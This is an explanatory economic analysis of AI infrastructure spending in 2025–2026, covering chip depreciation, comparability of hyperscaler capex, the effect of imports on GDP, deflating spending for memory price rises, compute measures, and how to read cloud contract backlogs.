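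Critics such as the investor Jim Chanos think AI chips have shorter economic lives than company accounts assume. Carpinelli and colleagues give two reasons for this view. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, and constant heat may make old ones fail. If companies have overestimated the chips' lives, they are overstating their profits now and will have to take write-offs later. But owners can move old chips to less demanding work, and slower progress in chip manufacturing may lengthen the replacement cycle. Carpinelli and colleagues also argue that the worry is overstated because the payback time is about a year.

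The payback argument is the weakest of these because it assumes full use at list prices. Even if a chip recovered its cost in a year, it could stop earning in its fourth, and it would then be wrong to spread its cost over six years in the accounts. Carpinelli and colleagues take more seriously the concern that frequent replacement reduces free cash flow, however profitable each generation of chips may be.

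Demand for chips depends more on how long they actually last than on their assumed life. A fleet of servers worth $600 billion needs $100 billion of replacements a year if the servers last six years, and $150 billion if they last four. Shorter lives reduce the hyperscalers' profits, but they would soften the fall in Nvidia's sales once the fleet stopped growing.

### Making the figures comparable

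Comparing companies' capital expenditure requires putting it on calendar quarters, because their fiscal years end at different times. Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Analysis* puts Microsoft's capex at $145.3 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in June 2026. That is about two-thirds of Amazon's $220 billion for calendar 2026, but on matching calendar years Microsoft's spending is 77 per cent of Amazon's. For Oracle, a fair estimate of July to September is two-thirds of its June–August quarter plus one-third of its September–November quarter. Older totals can have the same problem. Carpinelli and colleagues' $245 billion for large technology companies in 2024, for example, adds up fiscal years.

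The next step is to separate cash spending from leases, and short-lived assets from long-lived ones. Microsoft publishes enough detail to do both. CIO Dive reported capex of nearly $35 billion for July to September 2025, including $11.1 billion of finance leases for large data-centre sites. Cash payments have more than doubled since, according to 格隆汇's report on Microsoft's results, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

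| Microsoft | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capex | about $35 billion | $45.2 billion | about 30% |
| of which finance leases | $11.1 billion | $7.4 billion | –33% |
| of which everything else | about $24 billion | $37.8 billion | about 58% |
| Cash paid | under $20 billion | $39.4 billion | over 100% |
| Short-lived assets | about $17.5 billion | about $34 billion | about 95% |
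| Long-lived assets | about $17.5 billion | about $11 billion | about –35% |

So Microsoft's investment grew by 30 per cent, 58 per cent or more than 100 per cent, depending on which line of its accounts is used. The first two rates differ because Microsoft used fewer finance leases. The third is higher still because in 2025 Microsoft had received equipment that it hadn't yet paid for, while in 2026 it paid for slightly more than it received.

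The line for short-lived assets is the best guide to chip purchases, and it has almost doubled, partly because memory costs more. The fall in the line for long-lived assets is harder to interpret. Microsoft may be filling buildings it started earlier, which would mean fewer new sites to fill in two years. But the July change moved leases out of this line, and no one outside Microsoft can say how much of the fall that caused.

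Finally, planned spending needs to be separated from actual spending. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) puts the expected 2026 total for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. The companies gave their latest forecasts in late October. Rijo calculates that Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan, 23 to 42 per cent more than in the third.

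Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, by contrast, implies a sharp fall in spending in the fourth quarter. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) restates the company's results for the 12 months to September: $168.3 billion of cash from operations and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. Amazon must therefore have spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment. To reach $220 billion for the calendar year, it needs to spend only about $9 billion more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Even if a third of 2025's $128 billion was spent in its fourth quarter, the plan implies about $52 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, far below the $75.9 billion spent in the third. Either an unusually large share of payments fell in the third quarter or Amazon will exceed its plan.

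Commitments extend further into the future than plans and are an even poorer measure of current spending. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Adding any of that to 2026 capex would count money that Alphabet may not pay for years.

### The check against US investment data

Government statisticians measure investment independently of what companies choose to call capex. Klein calculates from the US national accounts that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3 per cent. The spending is now more than double its trend before ChatGPT, and most of the rise has come since the end of 2024. (Investment in software, which Klein treats separately, has stayed on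 its old trend.)

These statistics count a building as it is built, regardless of who owns it or how the tenant classifies the lease. Microsoft's new asset lives lowered its capex forecast by $15 billion without reducing US construction. The national figures also cover private companies and smaller cloud providers. But they include office computers and phone networks unrelated to AI, and exclude what American companies build abroad.

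A rough comparison suggests that the two sets of figures agree. US GDP is somewhat above $30 trillion a year, so a rise of 1.2 percentage points is a little under $400 billion. The six companies' capex has risen by about $670 billion a year since the start of 2025. Somewhat more than half of that increase would then have shown up as US investment, which is close to the US share of the world's data-centre capacity, roughly half in most estimates according to Carpinelli and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since other companies invest as well and the average for 2009 to 2024 is only an approximate baseline. But if the hyperscalers' capex had been mostly an accounting effect, US investment would not have risen this much.

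Official data also contain errors. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may record some AI servers as materials a firm uses up rather than as equipment that lasts for years, and may misjudge changes in their prices and performance. Both figures above are in current dollars, so higher prices raise them just as more equipment does.

### Why imports cancel much of the effect on GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from spending:

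GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a cloud company installs the $4.5 million rack in Texas and the $3 million of servers in it come from Mexico. Investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so US GDP rises by $1.5 million. Statisticians subtract imports because investment includes the servers, which Americans didn't make, not because imports reduce American production.

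Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from the contribution of technology investment (computers, related equipment and software) to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. This cut the first-quarter contribution from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3.

| 2025 | Growth in computer investment, annualised | Growth in computer imports | Contribution of technology to GDP growth, net of imports | GDP growth, annualised |
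|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 104% | 236% | 0.3 points | –0.6% |
| Second quarter | 62% | 47% | 0.6 points | 3.8% |
| Third quarter | 46% | 24% | 0.2 points | 4.3% |

(An annualised rate is one quarter's growth compounded over four quarters, so 104 per cent means an increase of about 19.5 per cent in the quarter.)

Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at around 20 per cent of GDP growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply a share closer to 15 per cent. Some claims at the time were far higher, such as the economist Jason Furman's attribution of 92 per cent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. The two findings are compatible because Furman was describing what Americans bought, including imports, while Carpinelli and colleagues were measuring US production. The research firm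 Evercore ISI reached a similar result for the first half of the year, and calculated that the investment boom would have accounted for 70 per cent of growth if imports were not subtracted.

The method probably understates the American share. Computer imports include laptops that households buy, which are not business investment, so subtracting all computer imports takes away too much. Timing can also distort a single quarter. If a company imports servers in March and installs them in May, the import lowers the first-quarter figure and the investment raises the second-quarter figure, which may partly explain why the first quarter looks so weak. Carpinelli and colleagues also note that a server assembled in Mexico enters the United States at a price that includes Nvidia's margin, which Nvidia earns largely through design work in California. GDP omits that work unless statisticians record it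 as an American export.

Adding up the output of each industry avoids some of these difficulties and also captures the services that existing data centres sell. Using this method, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology industries added 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 per cent of growth in the half-year. Those industries do much more than AI, so this estimate is probably too high for AI alone.

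A small contribution to GDP growth is therefore poor evidence of weak demand for AI. A server bought from Mexico reflects demand as much as one bought from Texas. GDP growth also depends on changes in investment and hardly at all on its level. If this spending stayed at 2.5 per cent of GDP while the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would contribute only 0.05 points to growth before subtracting imports, but businesses would be spending about $800 billion a year.

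## Separating price rises from added capacity

In 2026 a dollar of capex bought far less computer memory than a year earlier. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon had added about $20 billion to its plan for the year and attributed the increase to memory prices. If so, Amazon planned to spend 10 per cent more without expecting any extra computing capacity.

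### Deflation and the choice of index

Economists call the removal of price changes deflation, and the price index they divide by is the deflator. The formula is

1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) ÷ (1 + price growth)

If spending doubles while prices rise 25 per cent, the quantity bought rises by 60 per cent (2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6). People often subtract the 25 per cent price rise from the 100 per cent rise in spending instead, which gives 75 per cent. Subtraction works well enough when both rates are small, but the rates for AI hardware in 2026 are too large for it.

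Choosing the price index is harder than dividing spending by it. In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimated that the large cloud companies' capex would grow 98 per cent over the year. Assuming general inflation of 3 per cent, deflating by it gives real growth of 92 per cent. Deflating instead by the contract price of server memory, which TrendForce expected to rise by about 270 per cent during 2026, gives a fall of 46 per cent. Neither index fits, because general inflation includes many goods that cloud companies don't buy, and memory is only part of what they do buy. A suitable deflator has to weight the price of each item by that item's share of the companies' capex.

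### What Microsoft and Amazon disclosed

On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) forecast capex of about $190 billion for the calendar year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. The same purchases would have cost about $165 billion without the price rises, which therefore added about 15 per cent. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the effect fell more on short-lived assets, which made up about two-thirds of capex at the time. If it fell entirely on those assets, Microsoft was paying roughly 25 per cent more for them.

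Prices mattered more to the short-run growth rate. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in January to March and forecast more than $40 billion for the next quarter, with about $5 billion of the increase coming from component prices. Growth of 25 per cent in one quarter shrinks to about 10 per cent once that $5 billion is gone, and part of the remainder was finance leases. (Microsoft's later cuts to its forecast had other causes, so they aren't a sign that components got cheaper.)

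Amazon's $220 billion is 72 per cent more than the $128 billion it spent in 2025. Without the $20 billion, the increase is 56 per cent.

That 56 per cent is still not real growth, because Amazon was comparing memory prices with those assumed in its earlier plan. Memory prices were already rising in the second half of 2025, and the earlier plan of about $200 billion presumably allowed for some of that increase. Microsoft's $25 billion may have the same limitation. A company's own estimate of the price effect is therefore useful, but it usually helps explain why the forecast changed rather than how much more equipment the company is buying than last year.

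### An example with TrendForce's estimates

Answering the second question requires memory's share of spending and its price in both years. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) supplies most of this. It covers DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which stores data in solid-state drives (SSDs). TrendForce expects the two to account for 47 per cent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026. It puts the rise in server DRAM contract prices at 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and about a further 270 per cent during 2026. For data-centre SSDs, the rises are about 35 and 235 per cent.

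With capex in 2025 set at 100, capex in 2026 is 198, of which memory is 93 and everything else 105. If all memory cost four times its average 2025 price and no other price changed, the memory would have cost 23 at 2025 prices, and the total would have been 128. If only half of the memory spending went on products whose prices had quadrupled, and the other half on products whose prices hadn't risen, the memory would have cost 58 at 2025 prices.

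| 2025 capex = 100 | 2026, current prices | 2026 at 2025 prices, all memory up fourfold | 2026 at 2025 prices, half of memory up fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 93 | 23 | 58 |
| Everything else | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 198 | 128 | 163 |
| Growth on 2025 | 98% | 28% | 63% |

Between a third and 70 per cent of the added spending went to higher memory prices. Real growth is about 7 percentage points higher for every 10 per cent of memory spending not affected by the price rise.

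TrendForce has since raised its capex forecast. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce now expects capex at nine American and Chinese companies to grow 106 per cent in 2026, to $957 billion. If memory's share is unchanged, the range rises to 33–70 per cent.

### Annual averages and year-end prices

The factor of four comes from how prices moved over the two years. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reprinted TrendForce's quarterly estimates for server DRAM, and the index below uses the midpoint of each range. For 2025, the index assumes that prices were flat in the first half and then rose by the same percentage in each of the next two quarters.

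| Server DRAM contract price | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 100 | 128 | 164 | 123 |
| 2026 | 321 | 499 | 576 | 608 | 501 |

The price at the end of 2026 is 3.7 times the price at the end of 2025, which is TrendForce's 270 per cent increase. The average price for 2026 is 4.1 times the 2025 average, and the latest price is 4.9 times the 2025 average.

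Adjusting a full year's capex for memory prices requires annual average prices, because companies bought memory all year. The 3.7 figure is for comparing fourth-quarter capex with the fourth quarter of 2025. Using it for the full year would understate real growth by only a few percentage points in the example, but the distinction matters more for 2027. If memory prices stopped rising at the end of 2026, their 2027 average would still be 21 per cent above the 2026 average, so they would keep inflating annual capex growth for another year.

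### How much dearer was the memory that cloud companies bought?

They probably paid less than four times the 2025 price. High-bandwidth memory is sold under separate contracts, and Evertiq's table shows no change in the price of the latest version, HBM4, from the second quarter of 2026 to the fourth. Some long-term agreements signed since the spring also cap prices. TrendForce expected that from the third quarter, increases in server DRAM prices would fall mainly on customers without such agreements and on extra supplies bought outside them. The largest cloud companies are the most likely to have signed them.

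Worldwide sales put a rough ceiling on the rise in memory prices. Gartner (2026), the research firm, forecast that DRAM revenue would grow 246.6 per cent in 2026, to about 3.5 times its 2025 level. The average price of DRAM can't have risen by more than that unless the industry shipped less memory than in 2025. If shipments grew by 20 per cent, the average price rose to about 2.9 times its 2025 level. Server memory prices may have risen by more than the average, but with high-bandwidth memory included, a factor of three looks more realistic than four. If all memory prices tripled, real growth in the example would be 36 per cent.

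Microsoft's disclosure also suggests a smaller price effect. If 47 per cent of its $190 billion went on memory at four times the old price, higher memory prices would account for $67 billion, far more than the $25 billion that Microsoft reported for all components. At the same share of spending, memory prices would have risen only about 39 per cent even if memory accounted for all $25 billion. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, and part from memory inside the chips Microsoft buys, whose cost Microsoft may not count as a component price. The 47 per cent figure may also be too high.

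Digital Today reported lower estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts memory at 30 per cent of hyperscalers' capex in 2026, up from about 8 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and expects DRAM prices to more than double. With memory at 30 per cent of capex, real growth would be 53 per cent if prices rose fourfold and 68 per cent if they only doubled.

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is harder to believe. It puts memory at 68 per cent of capex, which on Telecompaper's total of more than $1.5 trillion comes to over $1 trillion for nine companies. Gartner forecasts memory sales of $1.08 trillion worldwide that year, including sales to makers of phones, laptops and cars, so the two forecasts can't both be right. TrendForce's August numbers also have capex growing 50 per cent in 2027. If memory's share rose from 47 to 68 per cent at the same time, spending on everything else would have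 to fall by about 9 per cent. For 2026, memory at 47 per cent of $957 billion in capex would be about 54 per cent of Gartner's world total of $837 billion, which is high but possible.

The evidence favours the upper half of the range for 2026, with real growth of perhaps 45 to 70 per cent, if other prices stayed the same.

### Nvidia's prices

Other prices probably didn't all stay the same. SemiAnalysis forecast that the price of Nvidia's B200, a chip from the generation before Vera Rubin, could rise by as much as 20 per cent by the end of 2026, partly because of memory costs. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers equalled about 27 per cent of their capex in the June quarter. If everything they bought from Nvidia had cost 20 per cent more all year, real growth in the example would fall by another 9 points. The true correction is smaller, because 20 per cent was the top of a forecast for one model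 at the end of the year. Part of that rise also reflects memory costs, which the example has already removed.

Nvidia seems to have absorbed some of the extra cost so far. The price of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that Nvidia's server racks use alongside high-bandwidth memory, rises roughly 3.5-fold during 2026, based on the midpoints in Evertiq's table. Nvidia's gross margin was slipping by the end of the year, which is consistent with costs rising faster than prices.

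TrendForce thinks that high-bandwidth memory could cost 70 to 140 per cent more in 2027, and that this gives Nvidia a justification for raising its own prices. To keep the gross margin of about 72.5 per cent that it forecasts for next year, Nvidia has to charge $3.64 more for every extra dollar its parts cost. If memory added $1,000 to the cost of making a chip, the price would rise by about $3,600, and the customer's capex would rise by the same amount without adding any computing capacity. Some of the 75 per cent revenue growth that Nvidia forecasts for next year could come from such price rises.

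Customers can also respond by buying systems with less memory. TrendForce has already seen demand move from high-capacity server modules to smaller ones. If a server comes with half the memory at the same price, its price has effectively risen, but a simple comparison of server prices would miss the increase.

### What higher prices reveal about demand

Deflation removes price rises from a measure of quantity, but those rises are also evidence about demand. A price rise caused by a factory fire leaves buyers with less than before, so if buyers get even slightly more while the price rises, they must want more than they used to at any given price.

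DRAM revenue rose by 59.5 per cent from the previous quarter in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because prices rose. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reports that the number of bits shipped grew only modestly. Server DRAM contract prices rose by 53 to 58 per cent in the same quarter. If all DRAM prices had risen at the midpoint of that range, the quantity sold would have grown by less than 3 per cent.

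Real growth of 3 per cent would correctly measure the increase in memory reaching customers, but it would be a poor measure of how much demand had grown, as Nvidia's sales were during the shortage. When supply expands, growth in purchases can instead overstate growth in demand. If memory prices fell by half in 2028 and purchases rose by 30 per cent, the extra purchases might only reflect the lower price.

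Some of the demand behind a price rise is also temporary. TrendForce noted that even buyers with enough memory for the second half of 2026 had a strong incentive to stock up before an expected shortage in 2027. Microsoft saw PC makers build up inventory early in 2026 as memory prices rose, which helped Windows sales. It then expected PC makers to draw down that inventory the next quarter, taking about 6 percentage points off Windows revenue growth. Cloud companies' stockpiles are harder to observe, but memory adds to their capex whether it is in a warehouse or a working server.

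### When the new chip is better than the old one

The example so far has ignored differences between chips. A new AI chip may cost 50 per cent more than its predecessor but do two and a half times the work, so it isn't obvious whether prices have gone up or down.

Suppose a buyer spends $30 million in one year on 1,000 chips at $30,000 each. The next year it spends $60 million on a new model that costs $45,000 per chip and does 2.5 times as much work. The old model is still on sale, now at $33,000. There are at least three ways to calculate the change in price.

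| Method | What it compares | Price change | Real growth when spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per chip | $30,000 with $45,000 | +50% | 33% |
| Matched model | The old chip at $30,000 and at $33,000 | +10% | 82% |
| Price per unit of work | $30,000 with $18,000 ($45,000 ÷ 2.5) | –40% | 233% |

A matched-model index follows the price of an identical product from one period to the next. A new product enters the index only once it has prices from two periods. This keeps the index from counting better quality as a price rise, and it works well if sellers cut the price of old models when better ones arrive, because the old model's price then reflects the improvement. During a shortage, sellers don't have to make those cuts, so old chips keep their prices and the index misses the better value of the new ones.

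Quality-adjusted indices try to put a value on the improvement. In the hedonic method, statisticians use data on many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory capacity. They then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features has changed. The price per unit of work in the table is a crude version of this with a single feature. The hedonic method's weakness is that somebody has to decide which features matter.

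US official statistics combine these approaches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes producer price indices for computers and semiconductors made in the United States, and separate indices for imports. Both mainly track the prices of matched models. For some products, the bureau also adjusts for quality when a new version replaces an old one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis draws on these indices to convert investment in current dollars into real investment.

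*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) found that one such index, the official producer price index for microprocessors, had almost stopped falling even though the chips were still improving quickly. Intel had stopped cutting the prices of older models when it launched new ones, so comparing the price of the same model over time no longer captured the improvement. The same problem arises with AI chips during a shortage.

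Published figures for real computer investment are probably less reliable than the nominal ones, because the price indices used to adjust for inflation are poorly suited to AI hardware. Most AI servers enter the United States as imports, so the import price indices matter more than the better-known producer price indices. Google's own chips have no list price for statisticians to collect. A general computer index also includes office laptops, in which memory is a different share of the cost than in AI servers.

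The best method depends on the use. The number of chips is the closest measure of chip factories' workload. Spending adjusted for the price per unit of work is a better measure of how much computing the buyer obtained, but its growth of 233 per cent overstates the growth in demand, because part of the increase is buyers' response to a 40 per cent fall in that price.

### Counting chips, computing power and megawatts

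Physical counts provide a check that appears to need no price index. TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), published three weeks before the memory estimates, forecasts that capex will rise by about 90 per cent and AI server shipments by nearly 31 per cent. Microsoft said in April that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in a quarter and was on course to double its total footprint in two years, or about 41 per cent a year. The 31 and 41 per cent rates are both far below capex growth and close to the deflated range.

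Computing power has grown much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers sell and how powerful those chips are. It estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| Measure | Growth in a year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud capex, current prices | 98% (2026) | Price changes |
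| Cloud capex, memory prices removed | 28–63% (2026) | Other price changes; better chips |
| AI servers shipped | about 31% (2026) | Number and power of the chips in each server |
| Microsoft's data-centre capacity | about 41% (planned average over two years) | Computing obtained per megawatt |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 150% (trend since 2024) | Memory, networking, and whether the chips are running |

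If the trend in computing power held in 2026, capex per unit of new computing power fell by about a fifth, despite higher memory prices. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts chips sold worldwide, while TrendForce covers the capex of a handful of companies. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in computing power has slowed, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

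The gap between server shipments and computing power comes mostly from more and better chips in each server. Computing power also grew faster than shipments for Google's TPUs over a single quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

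These are maximum speeds on a specification sheet. Chips running AI models often spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, which these figures don't reflect. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that takes memory and communication between chips into account. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The chips are the same in both cases, so the choice of quality measure alone nearly doubles the growth multiple. Some of the money spent on memory therefore bought a real improvement that the count of operations leaves out.

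The chip count also depends partly on prices. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates how the company's revenue divides among chip models, then uses estimated prices to calculate the number of units. If Nvidia raised its prices by 20 per cent and the estimates missed it, the count would show 20 per cent more chips than Nvidia had sold. Nvidia has occasionally disclosed total shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell chips, which keeps the error from accumulating. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. Most of its ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, so a difference of 20 per cent between two quarters may not reflect a real change.

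Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so its totals include some that are still waiting for a building or a power connection. It also makes no explicit deduction for chips that owners retire. This matters little while each year's purchases are much larger than those of several years earlier, but it would overstate the total stock if growth stopped.

Megawatts brought online are a closer measure of the capacity customers can use, and memory prices don't affect them. Their main drawback is that newer chips do more work with the same power, so a company could greatly increase its computing capacity by replacing old servers without adding any megawatts. Microsoft's gigawatt also includes ordinary cloud servers. Software can also add capacity that isn't included in any physical count. Microsoft reported 40 per cent more throughput for its most-used Copilot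 models after work on both software and hardware.

Power figures also vary in scope. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power draw of AI computing at "tens of gigawatts". The January figure comes from Epoch AI's chip database, which counts only the maximum draw of the chips themselves. A whole data centre typically draws about twice as much, once servers, networking and cooling are included, so the 10 gigawatts of chips in January would already have needed about 20 gigawatts of data centres. The two figures therefore don't show that capacity at least doubled in six months.

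## Reading the cloud backlog

Chip counts and megawatts measure computing capacity that companies have already bought, while backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that a cloud company hasn't yet delivered. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle had a combined backlog of about $2.5 trillion in November 2026, more than 20 times Exponential View's estimate of a year's AI revenue. Much of it is for ordinary cloud services and office software, and some of it won't become revenue until the mid-2030s.

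| Company | Backlog | Date | Mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 30 September 2026 | Azure (its cloud), Microsoft 365 and other business products |
| Amazon | $578 billion | 30 September 2026 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Google Cloud | $514 billion | 30 June 2026 | Cloud services |
| Oracle | $553 billion | 28 February 2026 | Cloud infrastructure |

Microsoft's figure comes from its *FY27 Q1* results release, and Amazon's from EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). Google's comes from MZ (2026), a former Microsoft cloud seller who went through the companies' filings for a Substack newsletter and still owns Microsoft shares. Oracle reported its figure in March. The four figures add up to $2.3 trillion, and later growth at Google and Oracle accounts for the rest of the $2.5 trillion.

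### What the accounting rules let in

Companies usually report backlog as remaining performance obligations (RPO). Under US rules, RPO is the total price of everything a company has promised to deliver under existing contracts, minus the revenue it has already recognised. A contract counts only if it is enforceable and the customer is likely to pay.

| Arrangement | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A minimum spend over five years | Yes, the part not yet delivered |
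| Pay-as-you-go use with no minimum | No |
| Use that the seller expects above the minimum | Generally no |
| An option to buy more later | No |
| A contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice | Only the period that neither side can escape |
| A contract of one year or less | The company may choose |

Backlog leaves out a lot of real demand because it doesn't count pay-by-use sales. Businesses paying by use provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and its backlog in June was only $10.8 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. When a customer accepts, Anthropic's backlog rises even if the customer uses no more tokens.

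Backlog changes from quarter to quarter as follows:

closing backlog = opening backlog + new commitments − revenue recognised from backlog ± changes to existing contracts

Microsoft's backlog was $678 billion in June 2026 and $677 billion in September. The company expected to turn about 30 per cent of the June amount into revenue within a year, or roughly $50 billion a quarter, so it must have signed about $50 billion of new commitments and renewals that quarter to keep the backlog nearly level.

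Microsoft's backlog, at $677 billion, was still 73 per cent higher than a year earlier. Yet AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports that bookings, the value of contracts signed during the quarter, fell 12 per cent. Both can be true because most of the backlog's growth came in a single earlier quarter. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows the backlog rising from $392 billion to $625 billion between September and December 2025, when OpenAI committed another $250 billion to Azure. If the backlog is still $677 billion at the end of December 2026, its annual growth rate will fall from 73 to 8 per cent.

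### How a large contract is built

MZ spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling Azure. A typical large deal started with a customer that already used a lot of Azure. The sales team listed the customer's planned projects, such as moving a data centre in year two and launching an analytics system in year four. The least certain projects tended to come last. The customer committed to the total spending in exchange for discounts and engineering help. Because the discount depended on that total, customers signed for the largest amount their boards would approve.

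The customer pays little or nothing at signing, and the cloud company bills it later for what it uses. If the customer has used less than it promised by the end of the contract, the cloud company can usually bill it for the difference. In MZ's experience, the two sides instead used the shortfall as leverage in negotiating the next contract, because neither wanted to damage the relationship.

The timing of use makes an enormous difference to near-term revenue. Suppose a customer commits $100 billion over ten years.

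| | Even use | Use grows 30% a year | Use grows 61% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in year 1 | $10.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Revenue in year 5 | $10.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Revenue in year 10 | $10.0 billion | $24.9 billion | $38.2 billion |
| Total for the first five years | $50.0 billion | $21.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Average wait for the revenue | 5.0 years | 6.9 years | 7.9 years |

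In all three cases, the customer pays the full $100 billion, and the first-day backlog is the same. Dividing the total by ten would overstate the first year's revenue about fourfold in the second case and nineteenfold in the third.

### Duration

Amazon publishes the average remaining life of its AWS contracts alongside the backlog. MZ found that the average stayed close to four years throughout 2024 and 2025, then rose to 5.5 years in March 2026 and 6.4 in June. One can use the change in the average to work out the life of the contracts Amazon added.

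| | Backlog | Average remaining life | Backlog × life |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $195 billion | 4.0 years | 780 |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | 6.4 years | 3,174 |
| Added | $301 billion | 2,394 ÷ 301 = 7.95 years | 2,394 |

(StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of Amazon's July call, also gives $496 billion.)

The calculation ignores that, over the year, customers used up part of the old contracts and the rest moved closer to their end. MZ reduced the old contracts to $155 billion with 3.2 years left, which gives 7.85 years for the new ones. Assuming customers used up half of the old backlog gives about 7.0 years. Rounding in Amazon's published figures changes the result by only about 0.1 years. The method also assumes that Amazon calculated the average the same way both times.

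MZ also concludes that customers will spend most of the money near the end of these contracts. If customers used a ten-year contract evenly, the average wait would be five years. For the average to be nearly eight years, use would have to grow by about 61 per cent a year, as in the last column of the earlier table.

That conclusion holds only if Amazon averages the dates when it expects to earn the revenue. If it averages the time until each contract ends, a ten-year contract counts as ten years no matter when the customer uses the service. The phrase "remaining life" seems to fit this second reading better. Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon runs to April 2036, so in June 2026 it had 9.8 years left. If all of it was in the June backlog, the other $191 billion of added contracts needed to average only 6.9 years, an ordinary length for a large cloud contract. The added contracts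 are long, but their length doesn't establish the 61 per cent growth rate.

Some of the spending also appears to start late. Amazon said in its first-quarter 2026 results that OpenAI's commitment to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity begins to ramp up in 2027.

Longer contracts inflate backlog growth much as higher prices inflate capex growth. Dividing the backlog by its average life roughly corrects for this. Amazon's backlog grew 154 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026, but its backlog per year of contract life grew 59 per cent, from $49 billion to $78 billion. AWS's revenue was growing at 37 per cent, so contracted demand was probably growing faster than current sales, but by much less than the growth in the total backlog suggests.

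### Conversion

Microsoft states what share of its backlog it expects to recognise as revenue within 12 months. According to MZ, the share fell to 25 per cent in December 2025 after two years at or above 40 per cent. It has since recovered to about 30 per cent. Multiplying the share by the backlog gives the dollar amount Microsoft expects to recognise within 12 months.

| | Backlog | Share due within 12 months | Amount due within 12 months |
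|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $368 billion | about 40% | about $147 billion |
| September 2025 | $392 billion | about 40% | about $157 billion |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | about 25% | about $156 billion |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | about 30% | about $203 billion |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | about 30% | about $203 billion |

Microsoft's backlog grew by $233 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but the amount due within a year hardly changed. The company seems to round the share due within a year to the nearest 5 per cent, so the amount could have risen or fallen by about $15 billion. Even so, nearly all the added commitments were for 2027 or later.

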